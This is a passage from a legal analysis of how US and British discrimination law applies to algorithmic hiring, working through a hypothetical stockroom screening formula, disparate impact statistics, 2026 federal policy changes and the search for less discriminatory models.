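American law is closer to this than the word "intentional" suggests. In *Manhart*, the department had no hostility toward women but still lost because its rule openly used sex. A pool in the United States that based its prices on sex-based pension ages would have the same problem under any statute that applied to it. The two systems differ more when a rule looks neutral and is closely tied to a protected trait, but nobody chose it for that reason.

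Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting system that had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's," as in "women's chess club captain." Nobody had asked for that, so an American plaintiff would have trouble proving intent to discriminate, at least for the period before the company found out. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that lawyers have been too quick to treat algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination, and that some common forms of it may be direct. The distinction matters because a British employer can justify indirect discrimination as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, but generally cannot justify direct discrimination unless it is based on age.

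Their argument is strongest when a criterion matches the trait exactly, as the pension ages did for people between 60 and 64. The stockroom's gap deduction would probably count as indirect discrimination even in Britain, since it also applies to 100 men. British courts also recognize direct discrimination when a rule is neutral but the trait influenced the decision-maker, consciously or not, as the House of Lords held in *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999). To apply this test to a model, a court has to decide whether a trained system can stand in for a decision-maker's mind.

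The burden of proof also differs between jurisdictions. In the United States, the burden of persuasion stays with the plaintiff. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, once the claimant proves facts from which a court could find discrimination in the absence of another explanation, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. EU directives contain a similar rule. An employer that can say only that the score was 0.53 might satisfy an American court at the second step, but in Britain it would still have to prove that sex played no part in the score.

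## Disparate impact, first step: finding the disparity and the practice that causes it

A plaintiff who cannot prove why someone added the career-gap deduction can still claim disparate impact. She must first show the disparity and the practice that causes it. The stockroom log lists each applicant's inputs and result for all 2,000 applicants, so an expert can do much of this with arithmetic.

### Counting who got through

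The formula passed 400 of the 1,000 men and 280 of the 1,000 women. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass, so the men's rate is 40 percent and the women's is 28 percent, which is 0.70 times the men's.

The best-known threshold for that ratio is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC, the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission adopted jointly in 1978. The agencies generally treated a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact. With 400 men passing, the stockroom needed 320 women to pass to meet the rule, and it fell 40 short. The rule guided enforcement but was never part of Title VII, and the EEOC has voted to drop it.

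Courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. Suppose the screen took no account of sex or anything related to it, and every applicant had the same 34 percent chance of passing (680 of 2,000). The men's and women's rates would still differ a little by luck. The standard deviation, which measures the usual size of such differences, is

√[0.34 × 0.66 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)] = 0.0212

or about 2.1 percentage points. The actual gap is 12 points, which is 5.7 standard deviations. Luck would produce a gap that large less than once in 50 million hiring rounds. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court repeated a rule of thumb that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance a doubtful explanation, though it has never made any number decisive.

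The ratio and the test can disagree, because only the test depends on how many people applied. If a small shop passes 10 of 25 men and 7 of 25 women, the rates are again 40 and 28 percent, but the gap is only 0.9 standard deviations and proves very little. If a national job board passes 340,000 of a million men and 338,000 of a million women, the ratio is 0.994, yet the gap is 3.0 standard deviations. With about a third of applicants passing, the smallest gap that reaches two standard deviations shrinks quickly as the log grows:

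| Applicants of each sex | Smallest gap that reaches two standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 100 | 13 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 4.2 points |
| 10,000 | 1.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.13 points |

One manager's hiring files seldom contain enough decisions to detect anything but a large disparity. A large vendor's log can contain enough to detect very small ones, and at that size almost any criterion will show a statistically significant difference between some pair of groups.

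Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether a small but statistically significant gap is enough. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), more than 99 percent of white police officers and more than 98 percent of Black officers passed a hair drug test. The ratio of the pass rates was about 0.99, but the First Circuit held that statistical significance was enough for the first step. Other appeals courts have also considered whether a gap is large enough to matter in practice. The ratio can also hide a large difference in failure rates, as it did in Boston, where Black officers failed several times as often as white officers. For very large logs, a court would do well to look at the number of people affected as well as the significance test. On the job board, an equal pass rate would have put 2,000 more women through, which is a real loss to them, but a difference of 0.2 points could come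 from something as minor as the time of day when men and women applied.

The significance test matters less for a fixed formula than for a manager's decisions. A manager might have judged poorly one day, or favored a few men for reasons that won't recur, and the test helps rule out that kind of luck. Because the stockroom formula is fixed, luck enters only through who happened to apply, and an expert can examine the formula's parts to find out why women did worse.

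### When the log does not record race or sex

The count of 280 women has to come from outside the log. Employers often collect race and sex on a separate voluntary form and keep that information from the person or software doing the scoring.

Until recently, employers with at least 100 workers also had to report the race and sex of their employees to the government each year on a form called the EEO-1. On December 8, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to end that requirement. WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Andrea Lucas, the agency's chair, thinks the reports encourage people to assume that disparities result from discrimination and push companies toward illegal quotas. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, pointed to a case against a waste management company accused of rejecting qualified women as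 garbage truck drivers. The reports showed that it employed one woman among roughly 50 people over four years.

The EEO-1 covered employees, not applicants, so it could not have supplied the stockroom comparison, but it helped investigators decide where to look. Lucas has argued that the agency can still subpoena such data, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). California, Illinois and several other states require similar reports, and major companies will probably keep collecting the data, according to WGAU's story.

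If the employer never asked applicants about their race or sex, an expert has to infer it. First names are a fair guide to sex. For race, the usual method combines surname and address, using census tables on the racial makeup of surnames and neighborhoods:

P(race | surname, address) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(address | race)

US rules generally bar lenders from asking about race outside mortgages, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding in lending cases. This method estimates the probability that an applicant is of a given race from her surname and neighborhood. Suppose that 40 percent of people with her surname are Black and 60 percent are white, and that a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in her neighborhood. The odds that she is Black are then 0.40 × 3 to 0.60 × 1, or 2 to 1, which is a two-thirds chance.

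The effect of errors in inferring group membership depends on whether they are connected to the decision. Errors unrelated to the score make a disparity look smaller. If an expert guesses sex from first names and is right for 95 percent of the stockroom's men and women, the ratio comes out at 0.73 instead of 0.70. At 80 percent accuracy it comes out at 0.81, which meets the four-fifths rule even though the formula's decisions are the same.

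Other mistakes in guessing race make a disparity look larger. Suppose a company has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants, and 600 of the Black applicants and 200 of the white ones live in the same district. Its screen passes 20 percent of applicants from that district and 50 percent of everyone else, whatever their race. Black applicants then pass at 32 percent and white applicants at 44 percent, a ratio of 0.73. An expert who labeled everyone in the district Black and everyone outside it white would find rates of 20 and 50 percent, a ratio of 0.40. Adding surnames reduces this error but does not remove it, because living in the district still makes a white applicant seem more likely to be Black. One safeguard is to ask a random sample of applicants how they identify and measure how often the guesses are wrong.

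### Isolating the practice

At the first step, plaintiffs must show both a disparity and the specific practice that causes it. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery relied on the fact that most cannery workers were nonwhite and most of the company's other workers were white. The Supreme Court held that these figures did not make a prima facie case. It required plaintiffs to isolate the practice responsible for the disparity, reasoning that employers who could be sued over workforce figures alone might adopt racial quotas to protect themselves. In 1991 Congress overrode *Wards Cove* on the employer's burden but kept this requirement.

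The requirement can be hard to meet when managers weigh everything together in their heads. For the stockroom, the expert sorts the applicants by whether they had a career gap of more than six months:

| | Men who applied | Men who passed | Women who applied | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 900 | 396 (44%) | 600 | 264 (44%) |
| Gap | 100 | 4 (4%) | 400 | 16 (4%) |
| All | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 1,000 | 280 (28%) |

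Men and women pass at the same rate within each row. The overall rates differ only because 400 women but just 100 men are in the row where almost nobody passes.

The table doesn't prove that the deduction causes the disparity, because people with gaps might also have less experience. The expert can test this by setting the deduction to zero and re-running all 2,000 applications. If 44 percent of the applicants with gaps then pass, the same as everyone else, 440 men and 440 women pass, the ratio is 1, and the deduction accounts for the whole disparity. If only 10 percent of the applicants with gaps pass, the ratio rises no higher than 0.75, and the plaintiff needs to challenge the weight on experience as well.

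The employer can use the same method to show that a practice does not cause the disparity, in which case Title VII does not require it to justify the practice. For example, if removing the points for a forklift certificate left women just as far behind, the employer would not have to justify those points.

The employer might also answer that it isn't responsible for women's career gaps, which usually come from decisions about children and care that it didn't make. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a housing case, the Supreme Court wanted to protect defendants from liability for disparities they did not create. But Duke Power lost *Griggs* even though it had not created the segregated schools that left many Black workers without a diploma. The re-run gives a workable way to draw the line, because it separates the career gaps, which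 existed before the women applied, from the interviews they lost because the formula counted those gaps.

### When a learned model counts as one practice

Title VII makes an exception to the specific-practice rule. If the plaintiff demonstrates that the elements of a decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis," a court may treat the whole process as one practice.

Learned models can be hard to separate even when the employer has stored every part. Suppose a model uses two inputs, the career-gap field and the difference between an applicant's years of experience and the years since she left school. It subtracts 0.10 if either one indicates a long gap, and never subtracts it twice. If both inputs identify the same people, blanking either one and re-running the applications changes nothing, because the other still triggers the subtraction. An expert who removes one input at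 a time would find that neither causes the disparity, although together they cause all of it. The expert can remove both at once to find the effect, but a model with 30 inputs has more than a billion combinations.

If an expert blanks out an input that was always present in training, the model may give meaningless scores, so a changed result may reflect only the unfamiliar data. A language model that reads a résumé as running text has no separate inputs to remove.

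The limited legislative history supports treating such models as one practice. Congress told courts to rely on a single interpretive memorandum for this part of the 1991 law. The memorandum allows courts to analyze parts that work together as one practice, and gives the example of the minimum height and weight that Alabama required of prison guards as a measure of strength. The Supreme Court had considered the two requirements together in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), where they would have excluded about 41 percent of American women and less than 1 percent of men. A model that combines dozens of facts into one estimate of reliability is similar. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case against a vendor of hiring software, the plaintiff named the vendor's screening tools as the practice, and the judge let the disparate impact claim proceed.

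Still, a plaintiff should not expect a court to accept "the algorithm" whenever the system is complicated, since she has to prove that its elements cannot be separated. The more an employer stores, the more her expert can test, and the harder this becomes. People also make separate choices around even the most opaque model, and an expert can vary these one at a time:

- the pass mark, by applying a different one to the stored scores
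- the prompt, by deleting a sentence and running the applications again
- the target outcome or the training data, by retraining

At Firm A, where supervisors gave women lower ratings, the most accurate description of the practice would be choosing those ratings as the outcome to predict. If the gap comes from details in a hiring prompt, as it did in Karvonen and Marks's tests, a plaintiff could name those sentences as the practice. A court has good reason to ask for this much detail when an expert can change one element and get a stable answer, but little reason when the effect of each input depends on all the others.

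Plaintiffs who claim age discrimination cannot use the exception. Congress did not extend the 1991 disparate impact amendment to the age statute, and *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) held that *Wards Cove* still governs age claims. A rejected 58-year-old applicant would therefore have to argue that the model itself is the specific practice.

### Several stages and several versions

Most employers choose people in stages, and a later stage can hide a disparity caused by an earlier one. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state required candidates for promotion to supervisor to pass a written test. Of the 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54 percent), compared with 206 of the 259 white candidates (80 percent). The state then promoted 11 of the Black candidates and 35 of the white ones, so Black candidates had the higher promotion rate, 23 percent against 14 percent. The state argued that this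 final result, the "bottom line," defeated the claim.

The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. It held that Title VII protects each individual's opportunity to compete, so a fair overall result was no defense against claims by the people the test had excluded. Likewise, the stockroom company could not defend its formula by showing that it later hired 20 men and 20 women from those who passed. If a log records every stage, it is easy to calculate a separate pass rate for each, including automatic knock-out questions that the company may not think of as a stage.

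The overrides need their own count because the formula and the overrides are separate practices with separate causes. If a manager advanced 27 men and 3 women who had failed, 427 men and 283 women would reach an interview and the ratio would fall from 0.70 to 0.66. *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) allows disparate impact challenges to managers' discretion as well as to tests.

Updates to a system create a different problem. Suppose another company ran one model in the spring and a stricter one in the fall:

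| | Men who applied | Men who passed | Women who applied | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring model | 800 | 400 (50%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Fall model | 200 | 50 (25%) | 800 | 200 (25%) |
| Whole year | 1,000 | 450 (45%) | 1,000 | 300 (30%) |

The ratio for the year is 0.67, but neither model passed men more often than women. The ratio is low because most of the women applied after the company tightened the screen. Any claim the plaintiff has would concern the company's decision to do so when it did. Combining versions can also hide a disparity, as when each model favors men but most of the women applied while the easier one was in use.

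Dividing the log by version can also weaken a valid claim. Suppose an employer updates its model every month, and the model passes 10 of 25 men and 7 of 25 women each month. The disparity in any single month is far from statistically significant. An expert can compare men and women within each month and then combine the twelve comparisons, which gives a disparity of 3.1 standard deviations for the year. If the employer has stored all twelve models, the expert can also run the whole year's applicants through each one to see which update, if any, changed the result, a test that isn't possible with a manager who became stricter over the year.

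### The federal government's new position

A plaintiff can use any of these calculations in her own lawsuit, but the federal government has largely stopped supporting the disparate impact theory behind them. The change began with Executive Order 14281 of April 2025. The Justice Department quotes the order's objection that disparate impact liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes.

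Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act had long prohibited practices with discriminatory results, and states sometimes drew districts with minority majorities to comply. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court held that challengers can win under this section only if the evidence supports a "strong inference" that the state discriminated on purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* explains that Louisiana's second such district therefore had no legal justification. Just Security's *Callais Kills Voting Rights Act* argues that Congress amended the section in 1982 to cover results, and that the Court has turned it back into a ban on purposeful discrimination.

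States usually draw voting districts with computer algorithms. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Louisiana v. Callais*, the Court reasoned that minority voters' "opportunity" is whatever results from the permissible criteria the state gives the algorithm. If courts applied that reasoning to hiring, 280 passes in 1,000 would be the opportunity women had, because the stockroom formula uses only permissible criteria, and there would be no disparity left to explain. But Title VII is worded differently. Under it, the question is whether a practice "causes a disparate impact," which requires a comparison with another group.

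On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, applied *Callais* to employment. In response to a question from the EEOC's chair, it concluded that Title VII's disparate impact provisions were unconstitutional as the EEOC applied them. It reasoned that nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so employers who fear liability will hire by race to balance their figures, and that the government may not pressure employers into doing what the Constitution forbids the government itself to do.

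The opinion reads three limits into the provisions rather than calling for them to be struck down. An employer would need to show only that its practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and the office would presume that common screening methods, such as aptitude tests and background checks, are job related. The plaintiff would have to show an alternative that works just as well for the employer and costs it no more. These two limits affect the later steps. The third affects the first step, because it would require the plaintiff to identify the practice in her complaint and allege facts showing that it causes the disparity, and the stockroom applicant would have only a rejection email to work from.

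Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarizes a July 1 rebuttal by former EEOC leaders, including two former chairs. They argue that Title VII has always covered more than motive, because the 1964 text also forbids practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of employment opportunities. They say the office offers no evidence that the established rule pushes employers into race-based decisions, and that the office relies on Justice Antonin Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined. They also call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that lead employers to check automated systems for unjustified barriers.

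The opinion attacked the Uniform Guidelines in particular, mainly for requiring validation studies, which test whether a selection method predicts job performance. On December 8, the day it ended the EEO-1, the EEOC also rescinded nearly 50-year-old guidelines on hiring and promotion, according to the Associated Press. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026) identifies these as the selection standards in the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, and reports a 2–1 vote. The EEOC had planned the rescission for months. The law firm Ogletree had found it on the agency's regulatory agenda, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

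These changes affect what federal agencies will do but do not alter what Title VII requires. Husch Blackwell notes that such an opinion does not bind federal courts and that private plaintiffs can still sue. The firm advises employers to keep following the established rules. The opinion does not cover age claims, because age does not get the same constitutional protection as race. Judges can calculate ratios and standard deviations without the guidelines and will probably continue to do so, but employers have lost a familiar benchmark.

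State and local law may now matter more. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect on a protected group. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that rely on certain automated hiring tools to publish the results of an annual audit, which compares selection rates by sex and race much as the four-fifths rule does.

### If every motive were on record

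The Office of Legal Counsel accepts disparate impact only as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, a phrase it borrows from Scalia. A system that records its decisions can leave much less of that intent hidden.

A log could capture every motive behind the stockroom formula and prove that the developer added the gap deduction after a study of training needs, with no thought of women. On the smoke-out view, the claim should then fail however weak the study was, because a strong inference of intent is no longer possible. The claim would be even weaker against a learned model if training set the weight on career gaps and nobody noticed, because the record would prove that nobody had any purpose at all. An employer could then protect itself by leaving more of its choices to the training procedure, even though the 400 women with gaps would be no better off.

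Title VII doesn't read as if disparate-impact liability depends on a strong inference of intent. None of the three steps in a disparate-impact case lets an employer win by proving an innocent motive. The statute also denies damages to plaintiffs who prove only disparate impact, and it distinguishes such practices from "unlawful intentional discrimination." If liability did depend on a strong inference of intent, it would be odd to withhold the usual remedy for intentional discrimination. The office could fairly reply that an inference is weaker than proof and deserves a weaker remedy, but that doesn't explain why an employer who can disprove intent should still have to show that its practice is related to the job.

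*Griggs* is the harder problem for the office. The lower courts had found that Duke Power did not intend to discriminate, but the Supreme Court looked to consequences and ruled against the company anyway. The office responds that there was a serious possibility that Duke Power did intend to discriminate, because its jobs were rigidly segregated and it introduced its new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. It also cites the Court's reference to Aesop's fable of the fox and the stork, in which each animal serves the other a meal in a dish the guest can't eat from. The office notes that the host in the fable meant to exclude the guest.

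The history gives good grounds for suspecting Duke Power, but the Court accepted the finding that the company had no discriminatory intent and said that this did not save the requirements. It used the fable to explain that the dish had to be one every job seeker could use. Under *Griggs*, even a perfect log that proved the company's good faith would not have saved its diploma requirement.

The office's constitutional concern applies however well anyone can prove motive, and recorded systems make it more pressing. A company that can calculate its ratio every evening can hire to a number by shrinking the gap deduction a little at a time until 320 women pass. The specific-practice rule reduces this temptation because it focuses on whether the job needs a particular deduction, and a company that removes an unjustified deduction does not need a target. But the office says that a neutral change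 made to alter the racial balance is intentional discrimination. On that view, even removing the deduction could be unlawful if the company did it for that reason.

Disparate impact doctrine would have some use even under the smoke-out view, because no real log captures every motive. Where a motive is missing from the log, a large and unjustified disparity would still be useful evidence of it. But if the log records an innocent purpose, that purpose is a complete defense under the smoke-out view and irrelevant under the other view. *Griggs* and the 1991 law make it irrelevant, though the justices who decided *Callais* have already read one results test as a search for intent.

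## Disparate impact, second and third steps: business necessity and less discriminatory alternatives

The stockroom applicant has shown that the formula passes 40 percent of men and 28 percent of women, and that the deduction for career gaps causes the difference. The employer now has to justify the deduction. If it does, she can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same purpose with a smaller disparity. The decision log lists everyone the formula passed or rejected, but both steps also call for evidence of how well those people do the job, or would have done it.

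### What the employer has to prove

Title VII requires an employer's practice to be job related and consistent with business necessity. According to *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black et al., 2024), housing law instead requires a landlord to show that its practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest, and credit law requires a lender to show that its practice meets a legitimate business need.

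An employer usually defends a test by validating it, which means producing evidence that it measures something the job requires. Duke Power adopted its diploma and test requirements without validating them. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel would require less evidence because it presumes that common screening methods are job related.

Psychologists distinguish three kinds of validation study, and the Uniform Guidelines, which the EEOC has now rescinded, accepted all of them:

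- A criterion study compares people's scores with a later measure of how they did the job. The stockroom could check whether people with higher scores fill more orders correctly.
- A content study shows that the test is a sample of the work itself, such as driving a forklift around a course.
- A construct study shows that the test measures a trait, such as reliability, and that the trait matters in the job.

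A content study could justify using the forklift certificate if the job involves driving a forklift. A career gap is not a sample of any stockroom task. The company might call a gap a sign of unreliability, but it would then have to show that people with gaps are less reliable, and many of the women with gaps will have spent them caring for children. Its best chance of justifying the use of gaps is a criterion study, which would test whether they predict job performance.

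Training a model is something like running a criterion study, because it searches for the weights that best predict the chosen outcome. The employer can therefore have an accuracy figure before anyone sues, but a model that predicts well is not necessarily job related.

### Why accuracy on past hires is not enough

In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill defended its tests with a study that compared workers' scores with their supervisors' opinions of them. The Supreme Court found the study inadequate, partly because the supervisors had ranked workers against a standard so vague that nobody could tell what they had been judging.

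An employer that trains a model on supervisors' ratings faces the same objection. At the hypothetical Firm A, a gap predicted lower ratings only because supervisors rated women lower, yet the deduction would pass a study that used those ratings as its criterion. The employer would need independent evidence that the ratings reflect job performance, such as each worker's error rate in filling orders.

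The accuracy of a whole formula is also weak evidence that any one part of it improves prediction, since years of experience might account for nearly all of the accuracy. The applicant has identified the deduction as the practice that excludes women, so the employer must compare the formula's results with and without the deduction to show what it adds.

The comparison runs into the selective labels problem, because employers see outcomes only for the people they hired. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, point out that this makes accuracy much harder to measure than disparity once a system is in use, since measuring accuracy requires knowing how the rejected applicants would have done.

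In the stockroom, only 20 of the 500 applicants with long gaps passed, and each had at least ten years of experience, or nine years and a forklift certificate. Even if the company hired all 20, it would learn little about people like our applicant, who has seven years and a certificate.

Older records may help show how rejected applicants would have done. Version 2 of the formula had no deduction for long gaps, so the company will have hired some people with them under that version and can look up how they did. It can do the same for anyone hired because a manager overrode a low score. But managers choose whom to advance, and if one made exceptions only for people a trusted colleague had recommended, the success of those hires would exaggerate how well the other rejected applicants would have done. An employer that wants more reliable evidence can advance a few randomly chosen applicants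 who scored below the pass mark and track their performance.

### A formula without the deduction

If the employer has kept the applications and the training data, either side's expert can change the formula, re-run it and estimate the effects of the change. Suppose people with long gaps otherwise have the same mix of experience and certificates as everyone else. Without the deduction, and with the pass mark still at 0.60, 880 people pass. To bring the number back to 680, the expert raises the mark to 0.63. That excludes 200 people with eight years of experience and no certificate, who score 0.62.

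| | Current formula | No deduction, pass mark 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| Men who pass | 400 | 340 |
| Women who pass | 280 | 340 |
| People with a long gap who pass | 20 | 170 |
| Would do the job well if hired | 510 | 503 |

The same 530 people pass under both formulas, so the last row changes only because of the people who are dropped or added. The new formula drops 150 people who have no gap and score 0.62, and adds 150 who have a gap and score 0.63 or more without the deduction. Judging by past hires, 105 of the people it drops would have done the job well, compared with 98 of those it adds, so the total falls by seven. Our applicant scores exactly 0.63 and gets an interview.

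These estimates are less certain than they look. Suppose the figure for people with gaps comes from 26 people the company hired under version 2, of whom 17 (65 percent) did well. With so few people, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 47 to 84 percent. The new formula could therefore yield from about 475 to 530 good workers, and it might be better than the current one.

The uncertainty hurts whichever side has the burden of proof. At the second step that is the employer, and the difference between 65 and 70 percent, with only 26 people behind the lower figure, is weak evidence that the deduction helps at all. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets up the third step, where the applicant has the burden, as a statistical test that starts by assuming no less discriminatory alternative exists. The employer's model therefore stands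 if there is too little data to reject that assumption. A judge who holds the employer to its burden at the second step may never reach the third.

### Whether 503 is close enough to 510

If the employer justifies the deduction, a judge has to compare 510 with 503. Juries do not decide these claims, since Title VII offers no damages for disparate impact alone.

Congress did not specify how effective an alternative practice must be. The 1991 law tells courts to apply the concept as the law stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*, and the law on that day was unclear. In *Watson*, a year earlier, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor had written that an alternative must be equally effective and that its cost matters, but only three other justices joined that part of her opinion. The majority in *Wards Cove* adopted her view, and Congress then overrode that decision. *The Legal Duty to Search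 for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024), a shorter version of the same team's article, lists the standards that courts and agencies have used or proposed since. Some courts have asked for an alternative that is "equally effective" or "equally valid." The EEOC suggested "comparably effective" in 2023, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has refused to require equal effectiveness in housing cases.

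Lenders have had to turn these phrases into numbers. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025), a paper on using consumer protection law against discrimination, describes several rules of thumb that financial institutions use. Some accept an alternative that performs within one or two percentage points of the current model, and others accept one within the current model's margin of error. Others accept one that at least performs better than an earlier version of the company's own system.

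The stockroom alternative meets the one-or-two-point rule, because the share of good workers among those who pass drops only from 75 to 74 percent. It also falls within the margin of error, which for 510 out of 680 runs from about 488 to 532. Comparing it with version 2 would require records that the company may not have kept. The alternative would probably fail under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, which requires an alternative to work just as well and cost no more. The 2026 paper on selective labels uses a different strict standard, under which an alternative counts only if it is at least as accurate for each group separately.

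Cost can matter even when accuracy does not suffer. If the company dropped the deduction and left the pass mark at 0.60, everyone who passes now would still pass, so it would lose no good workers. But 160 more women and 40 more men would also pass, and the company would have to hold 200 more interviews. In *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* (1971), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said that avoiding extra administrative expense could not justify a discriminatory practice. Other courts have rejected expensive alternatives. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) shows that HUD has taken both positions. In 2020 it stressed that firms need not bear "materially greater costs," and in 2023 it said that some added cost would not defeat an alternative. Two hundred interviews seem a modest expense for removing the whole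 disparity, although a company with only one interviewer might reasonably disagree.

### Many models with the same accuracy

The stockroom alternative is slightly less accurate. With a learned model, the employer may not have to give up any accuracy, because training can produce many equally accurate models that make different mistakes. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity.

Suppose ten people apply for a job, five men and five women, and three of each would do it well. One model wrongly rejects two of the women and gets everyone else right, so it passes three men and one woman. Another wrongly rejects one man and one woman and gets everyone else right, so it passes two of each. Both are right about eight people out of ten, so an employer that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either. There are 45 ways to be wrong about exactly two people in ten, so 45 different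 patterns of decisions have this same accuracy.

How an employer's model treats different groups often depends on chance. Hays and colleagues note that developers usually train on a random subset of the data in a random order, so a second run can produce a model that performs as well as the first but treats groups differently than the first did. Black and colleagues conclude that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate and less discriminatory one almost always exists.

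That conclusion has limits. A perfect model makes no mistakes that a developer could redistribute. If more of the men than of the women would do the job well, a perfect model must pass men at a higher rate. Laufer and colleagues calculate how good a model has to be before this becomes a real obstacle. They measure performance as the share of suitable applicants the model accepts minus λ times the share of unsuitable ones it accepts, where λ is the weight the firm puts on that kind of mistake. A model with equal pass rates and at least the same performance exists whenever the current model scores no more than

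U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λ·n₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of suitable and unsuitable applicants, and b₁ and b₂ are the shares of each group that are suitable, with group 1 having the larger share.

Suppose 500 of the stockroom's 1,000 men and 400 of its 1,000 women would do the job well, and that λ is 1. A perfect screener passes those 900 people. The way to equalize the pass rates that lowers the score least is to accept 100 unsuitable women as well. They make up 9 percent of the 1,100 unsuitable applicants, so U* is 0.91. The current formula accepts 510 of the 900 suitable applicants (57 percent) and 170 of the 1,100 unsuitable ones (15 percent), so its score is 0.41. An employer with a formula that weak can't claim that the disparity was mathematically unavoidable. But the calculation assumes that someone knows in advance who will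 do well, so it does not show that anyone could build a better model from the information on an application form.

### Searching, and knowing when to stop

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas tested how much a simple search achieves. They used two public datasets, one for predicting which adults earn more than $50,000 a year and one for predicting who is a good credit risk. For each kind of model they trained 10,000 versions, either on random resamples of the training data or with different random starting points. They then drew up to 100 versions at a time, picked the one with the smallest disparity on one set of data, and checked it on another set that had played no part in the choice. These are the results for income, compared with the average version:

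| Model | Change in the gap between groups' selection rates | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 4.5 points smaller | 1.1 points worse (not statistically reliable) |
| Logistic regression | 1.7 points smaller | 1.9 points worse |
| Random forest, resampled data | 1.0 point smaller | 1.2 points better |
| Random forest, new random start | 0.6 points smaller | 1.3 points better |

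The search produced no reliable improvement on the credit data, which covered fewer people and started with a tiny disparity. Overall, retraining the same kind of model brought modest gains, sometimes with no tradeoff.

A search can do better if it varies more than the random elements of training. Gillis and colleagues trained five kinds of model with different inputs and settings, some with software designed to reduce disparities, and got 250 to 464 usable models for each of three datasets. Some of the most accurate models came from that software. Changing what a model predicts can also help, without new data. Black, Koepke and colleagues cite work on US tax audits in which researchers reduced disparities by predicting how much money an audit would recover, instead of only whether there was fraud, as earlier models had. At Firm A, changing what the model predicts would matter far more than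 training another hundred models on the same ratings.

Employers object that the search for less discriminatory alternatives could go on forever. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is, in general, too hard for any known efficient method, even for a firm that knows everything about its applicants. They also prove that such a firm can efficiently find a model as close to the least discriminatory one as it likes. The difficulty of finding the exact optimum therefore matters little to an employer if the law requires an alternative to be better by some meaningful amount.

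Hays and colleagues offer a rule for when a firm can stop searching for a less discriminatory model. The firm decides in advance what it costs to train one more model (c) and what it would pay for a one-point reduction in the disparity (b). It then trains models until it is confident that the expected reduction from another one is below c/b. If a model costs $50 to train and the firm values a point at $10,000, it can stop once it is confident that the expected reduction is less than 0.005 points. The researchers tested the method on public credit and housing data. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the disparity by no more than hundredths of a percent, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough.

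A firm could offer that calculation in court as proof that more retraining would have been pointless. But the firm picks b, so a firm that cares little about the disparity can stop early and still follow the rule. The calculation also covers only the training process the firm chose, so sixty models that all predict Firm A's ratings do not show what would have happened with a different target.

The plaintiff's side also has an opportunity for abuse. Laufer and colleagues point out that an expert with the old training data and the new log can always write a rule that accepts exactly the people in the training data who did well, and accepts the same share of men and women from the log. The rule has perfect accuracy on the first dataset and no disparity on the second, but it is useless for new applicants. Developers normally catch this by testing a model on data they have held back, but by the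 time of a lawsuit both sides have usually seen all the data. They would therefore have courts ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to perform well on new people, and be wary of a complicated model offered in place of a simple one. A court could test at least the disparity by having the expert hand over a finished model and then running it on applications that arrive afterward.

### Who has to look

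Title VII requires the plaintiff to carry out the third step, but she is badly placed to do so. She needs the employer's data, an expert and computing power, and the employer may refuse to hand over its model because it is a trade secret.

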